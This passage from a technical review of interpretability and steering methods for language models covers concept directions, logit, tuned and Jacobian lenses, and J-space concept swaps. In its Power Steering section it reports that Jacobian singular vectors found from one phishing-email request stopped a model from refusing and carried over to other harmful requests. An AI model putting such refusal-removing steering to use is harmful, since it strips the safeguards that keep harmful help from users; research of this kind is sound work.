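Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the hidden states with and without the concept, and tr sums the variances along all coordinates. S rises and falls across the layers. Henry cuts the network at the low points between peaks, so each segment contains one peak and the segments together cover every layer.

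Suppose a model has layers 0 to 23, and S peaks at layers 6 and 18 with a low point at layer 11. The first segment ends at layer 11, and the direction at that layer is the segment's settled direction. Layer 12, the first layer outside the segment, is its handoff layer. The second segment ends at layer 23. The absolute cosine similarity between u at a segment's first layer and u at its last layer measures the rotation across the segment. A lower value means a larger rotation, but a complete reversal counts as no rotation because the absolute value ignores the sign.

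The 493 combinations of model and concept had an average of 2.21 segments each. In 113 of them, a single segment covered the whole network, while 225 had two segments and the rest had three to seven. The average cosine across a segment was 0.285, an angle of about 73°. Directions turned substantially in every model, with cosines ranging from 0.103 in GPT-2 small to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Sampling noise can't explain turns this large. When Henry split the pairs into halves and estimated the direction from each half, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. That check used the layer where separation peaks. Estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier, so the true gap is somewhat smaller than the difference between 0.285 and 0.970.

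The choice of segments is a bigger problem. Short segments have fewer layers over which a direction can turn, and a segment's cosine correlates with its length at −0.53. Different settings for finding the peaks would change both the 0.285 and the 2.21 even if the models stayed the same, and Henry didn't test other settings. The largest turn between neighbouring layers is a more reliable figure. It averaged about 52° and hardly depended on segment length.

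"Settled" is also relative. For segments that end before the last layer, the settled direction had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, a turn of about 34°. That is slower than the typical turn within a segment, but still a substantial change. Henry didn't measure how much of a settled direction remains at the output.

### Whether settled directions make better probes

Henry judged a direction mainly by removing it. The operation

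h′ = h − (h·u)u

deletes the part of a hidden state that lies along u. If the direction carries the concept, removing it should reduce the separation between the two groups at the final layer. Removing the concept direction at the handoff layers reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions, in the 472 cases where removing it reduced separation at all.

Henry then compared removing each segment's settled direction at its handoff layer with removing its peak direction at its peak layer. Removing the settled direction reduced separation more in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). But the handoff layer nearly always comes after the peak, so removing a direction there leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept.

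The first version of the study, from May 2026, included a control for depth and attributed an extra 32.5 percentage points of reduction to settling. The August revision withdrew this claim because the control had removed a direction at only one layer, while the handoff method removed one for every segment and reached much deeper into the network. When the control used the same number of layers at similar depths, the handoff layers did better in only 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

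In six models, directions from the handoff layer were no better than directions from the peak at classifying new examples, which is a more ordinary test of a probe. So the evidence supports the claim that directions turn, but not that probes work especially well where the directions settle.

The method also works poorly on some models. Removing the direction increased separation in 22 of the 34 cases from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Henry couldn't establish why. In Gemma-2-2B, directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.760. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions, so 250 pairs were too few.

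### How whole prompts move

A concept's direction can change from layer to layer while the hidden states of texts that share the concept move closer together. The cosine between the concept's directions at two layers measures the change in direction. How close the texts are is measured by the distances between their hidden states at the same layer, which would stay the same if all the hidden states at that layer were rotated together.

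Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured these distances in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged the hidden states over a prompt's tokens to get one point per layer, and treated the sequence of points as a path. The path's length is the sum of its steps,

length = Σ ‖hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ‖

and its curvature is the average angle between one step and the next. Their convergence index compares prompts about the same thing, such as animals, with prompts about other things:

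index = mean distance to other categories − mean distance within the category

The index uses points rescaled to length 1. For example, if animal prompts were all 30° from one another and 60° from everything else, the distances would be 0.52 and 1, and the index would be 0.48.

The index started near zero and rose from about the middle of the network. It peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. Shuffling the category labels cut the peak to 0.02 or 0.03, so the grouping follows meaning. But this test used only 30 prompts, ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions.

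Prompts that required several steps of reasoning followed more sharply curved paths (0.71 to 0.83 radians) than prompts with small variations in wording (0.27 to 0.31). Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects how much computation a task needs. The two kinds of prompt also differ in wording and probably in length, and none of the controls accounts for these differences.

Pandey and colleagues also report that the two senses of an ambiguous word like "bank" start to separate about a fifth of the way through the network and end up around five times as far apart as they began. In the caption of the accompanying figure, they describe its values as "mock data", so this result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. They propose steering meaning in the middle half of the network and word choice in the last quarter, but they ran no interventions.

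### How context moves a word

Even at a fixed layer, a word has no single position. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat each word as a cloud of points, one for every context in which it appears. They measure the effect of a context by subtraction:

shift = h(word in the new context) − h(word in a neutral context)

The neutral context was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other prompts drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The researchers measured the shifts of about 1,000 words at 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth of 23 models from six families.

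Different words moved in different directions, and the strongest pattern among the shifts accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. But the shifts were partly aligned. Based on the spread that Hu and colleagues report, a typical shift was about 38° to 50° away from the average direction, compared with about 90° for unrelated vectors. One steering vector can therefore reproduce part of what a context does to many words, but not the part specific to each word.

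Some of this individual variation is related to the words' meanings. The shifts of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words, and words with many near neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations are modest (roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude) and come from English words in a handful of prompt templates.

Different models also arrange these clouds and shifts in similar ways. Hu and colleagues compared models using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities among a set of items, even if their coordinates differ. For most pairs of models, the score for word positions stayed above 0.7 at matching relative depths, such as halfway through both networks, with a small drop near the end.

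A stricter test used one model to predict shifts in another. For example, to predict how a context would move "apple" in Llama, the method found words that shifted in Qwen much as "apple" did, then averaged those words' shifts in Llama, giving the closest matches the most weight. The predictions were more accurate than random baselines in all three target models, both for the size of the shifts and for the part of their direction specific to each word.

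The shifts in more capable models were more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the reference model. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its correlation with model size was only 0.31 and wasn't statistically significant. Better training data could explain both the higher scores and the greater similarity.

### One region for each token

Directions and clouds describe where a concept's hidden states are. Because the model must eventually choose a token, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) instead defines a concept as the region of the final space containing every point λ at which a given token has the highest logit. The unembedding matrix divides the space into one such region per token.

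The cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A Laguerre diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance, so a centre with a large weight claims more space. For an unembedding layer with no added offsets, which is typical of current models, the centre is γ/2 and the weight is ‖γ‖²/4. Expanding the square shows why:

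‖λ − γ/2‖² − ‖γ‖²/4 = ‖λ‖² − λ·γ

The term ‖λ‖² is the same for every token, so the smallest weighted distance belongs to the token with the largest logit. In the three-word model, with λ = (−1, 1) after "He is my", the values are:

| Token | Centre | Weight | Squared distance minus weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| mother | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 |
| friend | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 5 |

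"Father" has the smallest value, so λ lies in the "father" cell. If ordinary steering moves λ straight to the right, λ enters the "mother" cell when its first coordinate passes 0 and overshoots into the "friend" cell when that coordinate passes 2.

Each cell is convex, and a flat boundary can separate any two of them. A category such as "pet" is the union of the cells for "dog", "cat" and so on. A union of cells may not be convex, so two categories may not be linearly separable even though the cells of any two tokens are. Cells depend only on which token is most probable, so a λ that gives "mother" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% are in the same cell.

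Ma and Wolfinger trace the cells back through earlier layers by treating each layer as a patchwork of linear maps. Within one patch, a flat boundary at the output corresponds to a flat boundary at the input, so each cell corresponds to a collection of smaller, flat-sided regions one layer earlier. Repeating this step gives each token a tree of regions that lead to it. But attention also brings in information from other positions, which can move a hidden state from one tree to another.

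The resulting method, Geometric Lens, reads a concept from a hidden state at any layer without training. Ma and Wolfinger report that it recovers the correct fact when misleading material in the prompt interferes with the answer. The boundaries are exactly flat only for layers made of linear pieces. Many current models use smooth activation functions, which would bend the boundaries.

### Predicting which layer will respond

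A simpler check is whether a hidden state is already in the right cell. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to each layer's hidden states, a technique called the logit lens. Its measure, A_lin, needs no training and is the fraction of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest logit.

Billa tested it on Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, with five kinds of task, such as arithmetic, capitals and continuing a sequence like "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For all five, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 and peaked between layers 23 and 25, at values from 0.28 to 0.71. Billa then steered prompts towards a chosen answer with a difference of means and measured how much the probability of that answer rose. Across layers, the rank correlation between A_lin and this rise was between 0.72 and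 0.87, depending on the task.

Both quantities increase with depth, so some correlation is inevitable. After controlling for layer number, the correlation was 0.51 across all five tasks together and no longer statistically significant for geography alone. The simple rule of always steering at layer 24, the second to last, also did well. It gave the best or almost the best result for three tasks, 92% of the best effect for arithmetic and 79% for geography. Choosing the layer by A_lin did slightly better, as long as Billa excluded the final layer. With that layer included, this method selected layer 25 for geography, where steering had almost no effect. Three of the five steering directions came from ten or fewer examples of the target answer.

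A_lin may be more useful for predicting which concepts will respond to steering at all. Billa compared 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, in five models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between a concept's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Much of this correlation comes from concepts with both values close to zero. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

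In the clearest demonstration, Billa changed a model's answers from London to Paris by averaging the activations from 20 prompts with each answer and adding the difference between the two averages at one layer.

| Model | Layer | A_lin | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 (middle) | 0 | none |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 0.20 | redirected to Paris |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 8 (middle) | 0 | none |
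| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 13 | 0.60 | redirected to Paris |

When steered at layer 22, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, which many researchers choose by default, did not change the text.

A linear probe distinguished the target answers from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering did nothing. The information may therefore be linear even where A_lin is zero, but lie along directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't use. Billa instead interprets a zero A_lin as a sign that the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly, if a small neural network can still recover the answer.

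These tests all use single-token answers, which suit a next-token measure. They don't overturn the evidence that middle layers work best for broader traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy. For those traits, a direction that keeps changing from layer to layer may still be a problem. Henry mentions a small pilot on sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which one fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep layers, while a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect of all. The pilot covered one concept in one model, and nobody checked whether the most strongly steered text was still coherent.

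### What happens to an early push

Steering can work well at early layers if the vector is learned through training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics, rewarding correct answers and adjusting only one vector at one layer. Training the whole of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 43.8%. Training a single vector near the middle of the network raised it to about 40%, and even one at layer 0 raised it to 35.1%.

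Sinii and colleagues tested whether an early vector turns into the later ones as it passes through the network. They ran the model with and without each vector, measured the difference in hidden states at every later layer, and compared it with the vector they had trained at that layer. The similarity fell quickly, and within a few layers the two were nearly at right angles.

Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so this result shows only that the change made at the earlier layer doesn't turn into the later layer's vector. The two may still have the same effect, because perpendicular vectors can sometimes cause the same behaviour. When the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 and forced them to be perpendicular to the originals, the new ones performed worse, which makes it less likely that many unrelated directions would work equally well.

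The effects of the early push also stay partly aligned across tokens. In Qwen, their average cosine similarity with their common direction stayed above 0.3, and they became more alike again towards the end. By the final layer, the average effects of vectors from all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. So vectors that were nearly perpendicular to each other's effects in earlier layers changed the final state in similar ways.

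The last layer's vector was the exception, with a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. No later layer processes it, so it can only change the logits directly. In Qwen it mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave about 75% of the vector's improvement in accuracy.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured first word was "Step", but the last-layer vector resembled no single token closely and gave a smaller improvement. When the model always chose its most likely next token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector also affects every later token, while the added word changes only the start of the answer.

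## Carrying the unembedding matrix back to earlier layers

The unembedding matrix shows which words a push will favour, but only for pushes made at the output, so several methods try to give each inner layer its own unembedding matrix. A researcher can then read a hidden state halfway through the network as a list of words, and steer along directions that each correspond to a word.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

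The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering would succeed. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens works well near the output, where the remaining layers add little to the hidden state, but much worse early in the network. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known problems: the covariance of the hidden states differs more between layers that are further apart, readings from early layers are unreliable and biased towards some tokens, and the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

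A change of coordinates between layers can make the logit lens misleading, as in the three-word model. Suppose the layers after layer 10 swap the two coordinates, so that a hidden state of (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1) at the output, where "father" is by far the most likely word. The logit lens applies the unembedding vectors directly to (1, −1), which gives "father" a logit of −2, "mother" 0 and "friend" 3, so its top word is "friend" even though the model's final prediction is "father".

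*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the offset b so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This method gave more accurate and less biased predictions than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

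But a lens that predicts the final answer well can miss the steps that lead to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic describe a question that their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer with "red" only after identifying Mars. The tuned lens read "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, whereas their own method read "color", then "Mars", then "red". In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix A barely differed from the identity matrix, so the lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the vector b, which is the same for every text.

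### Averaging the Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how the later layers respond to a change in the hidden state. Take a text, a position t in it and a position t′ that is either the same or later. The Jacobian here runs from the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t to the last hidden state at position t′. Averaging over all such pairs of positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, gives one matrix per layer:

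J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the three-word example, J_ℓ swaps the two coordinates, so (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1), which gives "father". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

The Jacobian for a single text would describe that text more accurately than an average, but it mixes the model's general tendency to say "France" with the particular use that the text makes of the concept. In a question about the capital of France, for example, strengthening "France" in the hidden state mostly makes "Paris" more likely. In other texts it might favour "French" or "Europe". Averaging over many unrelated texts should largely cancel out these particular uses and leave the general tendency.

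The later positions matter because models often prepare information before they need it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", several words before it can use the answer. The reviewer notes that versions of the J-lens limited to the same position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from later positions.

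The review also explains why a Jacobian can reveal steps that the tuned lens skips. The tuned lens is fitted to predict the outputs that usually follow a hidden state, so it includes anything later layers tend to work out from that state. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off much new processing, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

### One direction for each word

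The row of W_U J_ℓ for a token y is the vector

v(y) = J_ℓᵀ γ(y)

The vector v(y) is the unembedding vector of token y carried back to layer ℓ. If we add a small vector δ to the hidden state, δ·v(y) estimates the average change in the logit of y at that position and later ones, ignoring the final normalisation. FishBack carries a probe back in the same way, but uses a Jacobian for the text being steered.

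Yao and colleagues' argument implies that v(y) is a probe, but Gurnee and colleagues also add these vectors to hidden states. The definition doesn't guarantee that this steers cleanly, so the case for doing it depends on experiments.

Each layer has as many of these directions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is far more than the number of dimensions. Almost any hidden state can therefore be written as a sum of them, in many ways, and the fact that such a sum exists is uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, with no negative weights:

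h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of all points that can be written exactly in this form, usually with k no larger than 25. Each choice of k directions gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The weights resemble barycentric coordinates but don't have to sum to one. A hidden state's J-space component is a point in the J-space close to that state, found by a step-by-step search.

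The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a median of about 25 directions, adding another improved the approximation no more than adding a random direction did. Even with that many directions, the J-space component explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions, so most of what a hidden state contains lies outside the J-space.

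### How to swap two concepts

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues exchange a hidden state's coordinates along two of these directions. Let V be the matrix with the two directions, v(spider) and v(ant), as its columns. The swap has three steps:

1. Calculate the two coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V.
2. Exchange the two numbers to get c′.
3. Set h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

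For example, let v(spider) = (1, 0, 0), v(ant) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 2). The coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", because

3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0)

Exchanging them gives h′ = (2.8, 2.4, 2). The third number doesn't change, and neither does anything else at right angles to both directions. The pseudo-inverse is necessary because the directions overlap. The dot product of h with v(ant) is 2.8, but most of that comes from h's "spider" component.

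The swap can still affect other words. If the direction for "web" isn't perpendicular to the two being swapped, its reading may change too.

### Swaps in reasoning and report

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but it is detectable with the J-lens in the middle layers. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position changed the answer to "6".

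Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that each required one unstated step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept ranked first in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These swaps might work even if the model doesn't use the swapped concept as an intermediate step. For example, if the direction for "France" contains some of the direction for "Paris", swapping countries also swaps capitals. To check, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer.

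In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to say "Soccer", swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it say "Rugby".

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. For both kinds of task, they computed concept vectors from differences between average hidden states, without using the J-lens, and split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance for the naming task and 10% to 15% for the two-step questions.

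| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because later layers could use the remainder to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. Holding the relevant coordinates at their original values prevented this and removed most of the remaining effect. The naming result is partly built into the method, since the J-lens finds directions that affect the model's output words. The result for two-step questions is more surprising, because the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

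One concept can also affect several different answers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, and none of the number swaps did. The failures tended to involve concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens reading before the swap.

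### What the model can do without the J-space

In some tasks, the model uses the same information without depending on its J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in one language and swapped that language's J-lens direction for another's across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language Claude named, and it changed the famous author Claude gave for that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages, even though the language's name appeared in the J-lens output about equally often in all the tasks.

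To test a wider range of abilities, they removed the J-space's strongest contents. At each position in each layer of a chosen band, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and set the hidden state's projection onto each to zero. They left alone the directions for the ten words the unaltered model was most likely to output next, so that the test wouldn't just block the model's answer.

With the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed, while performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. The model did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because the written steps served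 some of the J-space's function.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that don't need the J-space as more automatic, but acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need it.

### Three bands of layers

In the Claude models, the J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it finds abstract concepts, and the same concept often ranks first across several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the word the model will write next.

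When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed the intermediate results in the middle band. The number 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

*J-Space* (2026) found the same kind of progression with a version of the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens gave words like "been" and "not" in lower layers, and "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

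The noise in early layers could mean that they contain no such concepts, or that the J-lens can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues found partial evidence without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, then measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country's state or the other and jumped between them. So something in the model changes at that depth, but this doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain no readable concepts.

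The effect of a direction also varies within the middle band. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as one describing croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the later part of the band made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either request. Removing it in the earlier part barely affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. This matters for steering because an early "France" direction can help the model avoid saying "France".

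### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On the two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens directions also succeeded more often. Averaging over only ten texts was enough for the J-lens to beat both alternatives.

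*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a more precise account of the averaging, which favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and texts. Measurements on open models were consistent with this. The lens could therefore easily miss a concept whose effect on the output varies greatly from text to text.

The average may also combine two kinds of effect. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the largest entries in the Jacobian describe either a position's effect on its own output or the effects of a few unusually influential positions. The paper proposes keeping only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects, or computing a separate lens for each kind of effect.

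The final layer isn't a suitable target for every architecture either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, a lens aimed at the final state gave unusable readings. Lenses with other targets worked, and steering along their directions had the predicted effects.

### Concepts that take more than one token

The J-lens has one direction for each token, but many words and ideas need several tokens. When a question depends on photosynthesis, for example, it can return only the fragment "phot". It also returns a list of words without showing how they relate, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret some of the readings at all.

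The template lens, a proposed extension, starts from passages that lead up to a particular word. It averages the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracts the average for all words, and multiplies the result by a regularised inverse of the covariance matrix. The same formula gives the ideal linear probe for separating bell-shaped clouds of hidden states, here those from passages that lead to the chosen word and those from passages that lead to others. Under idealised conditions, the resulting vector also approximates the averaged gradient that the J-lens measures.

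The template lens can read "photosynthesis" as a whole. When a model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of their names didn't produce this change. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

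### Attempts to repeat the results

The outside reviewer was convinced that models store intermediate steps in a shared form and that the J-lens can find some of them, but was less sure about the detailed claims about the J-space's structure. With two collaborators, the reviewer tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, computing the lens from 25 texts. The experiments on multilingual questions and misspelled words worked, and swaps in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

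The most informative disagreement was on the two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. One would expect this if "France" and "Paris" were linearly related and the model wasn't using the country as a separate step. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy. For now, the evidence that swaps change a true intermediate step is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

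The reviewer also expects errors in the directions to matter more for steering than for reading. Removing an imperfect direction leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder to compensate also adds more of the error. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) similarly found that the J-lens seemed more useful for reading Minerva-7B than for intervening on it. The J-lens detected suppressed content in four cases that the logit lens missed, and missed none that the logit lens detected, but four cases are too few for the difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.125). Neuronpedia, a website that offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, warns that swaps easily push smaller models too far.

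An independent test on GPT-2 was more negative. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its typical rank for that token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. Computing it from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved its rankings a great deal, which suggests that unusual hidden states at the start distort the average, but it still did worse than the logit lens.

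This doesn't contradict the main claim about the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token, which they think is because it is meant to find intermediate concepts instead. It is harder to explain why, on GPT-2, the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five positions further ahead, since its average includes effects on later positions. But neither GPT-2 test checked for unstated intermediate concepts, which very small models may rarely use, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Whether the J-lens finds anything useful in such small models remains open.

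### Steering without a vocabulary

The Jacobian can also provide steering vectors without reference to words. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, call their method Power Steering. They take the Jacobian J from an earlier layer to a later one and look for the vector v of length 1 that changes the later layer most. This vector maximises ‖Jv‖ and is known as the top right singular vector of J.

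To find it, they start with a random vector v, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. Each round enlarges the parts of v that have the most effect. For example, if the layers in between triple the first coordinate and halve the second, one round turns (1, 1) into (9, 0.25) before rescaling, which is almost parallel to the first axis. A version that finds several vectors at once takes the equivalent of about 15 runs of the model per pair of layers, without computing the whole matrix.

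FishBack's matrix G has a similar form, but FishBack uses it to avoid large side effects, while Power Steering looks for directions with large effects of any kind. Power Steering doesn't predict what those effects will be, so a researcher has to steer with each vector and its negative and read the results.

The search takes little enough compute to cover every pair of layers. Ayyub and Strand used a single request for a phishing email to find vectors that stopped a model from refusing, and some of these also worked on other kinds of harmful request. On Qwen3-14B, Power Steering was stronger than a difference of means and close in strength to a search method that needs more compute.

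It can also bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't use. Given problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually guessed and was right about 6% of the time. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers made the model write out the steps and raised its accuracy to 90%. The model could already do 97.5% of the multiplications when asked directly, so the vector probably changed how it approached the problem without adding a new skill. On harder word problems, where the unsteered model was already right 79% of the time, the same vector lowered its accuracy to 68%.

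## Reading and steering a hidden state in its own context

The Jacobian lens gives each token one direction per layer and uses it for every text. But the layers above a hidden state also attend to the earlier words, so a push that makes "mother" more likely in one sentence may have little effect in another. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the directions separately for each hidden state. They tested this on SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, and OLMo3-7B, which has 32.

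The fixed directions were far from the direction that raised a token's score fastest in the text at hand. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the angle between them averaged 75° for the logit lens and 77° for the J-lens. Four layers before the output, it was still at least 41° for both lenses.

### Two directions for each token

The method starts from the centred logit, which is a token's logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. The gradient of this number with respect to the hidden state is the token's lexical readout:

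b(y) = Jᵀ(γ(y) − mean(γ))

Here J is the Jacobian from this particular hidden state to the final state λ at the same position, with the hidden states at earlier positions held fixed. For a small push of a given length, the readout is the direction that raises the centred logit of y the most, though it can also raise those of other tokens.

To raise one token and leave the rest alone, Gu and colleagues first solve the problem at the output. They look for the vector whose dot products with the unembedding vectors come closest, in least squares, to 1 for the token y and 0 for every other token. The answer is

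s_out(y) = (Σ γγᵀ)⁻¹ γ(y)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. They then carry this vector back to the inner layer with the pseudo-inverse of the Jacobian:

s(y) = J⁺ s_out(y)

This is the token's lexical basis vector. It is the smallest change to the hidden state among those whose first-order effect on λ is closest to s_out(y).

The three-word model shows how different the two directions can be. Suppose the remaining layers triple the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, and ignore normalisation. The unembedding vector of "mother" minus the average of all three is (1/3, 2/3), so the readout is (1, 2/3). Adding s_out for "mother", which is (0.36, 0.57), at the output raises "mother" by 0.93, "father" by 0.21 and "friend" by 0.14. To produce that change, the hidden state has to move by (0.12, 0.57), because the later layers triple the first number. The table compares moves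 of length 1 in the two directions.

| Direction of the move | Change for "father" | Change for "mother" | Change for "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
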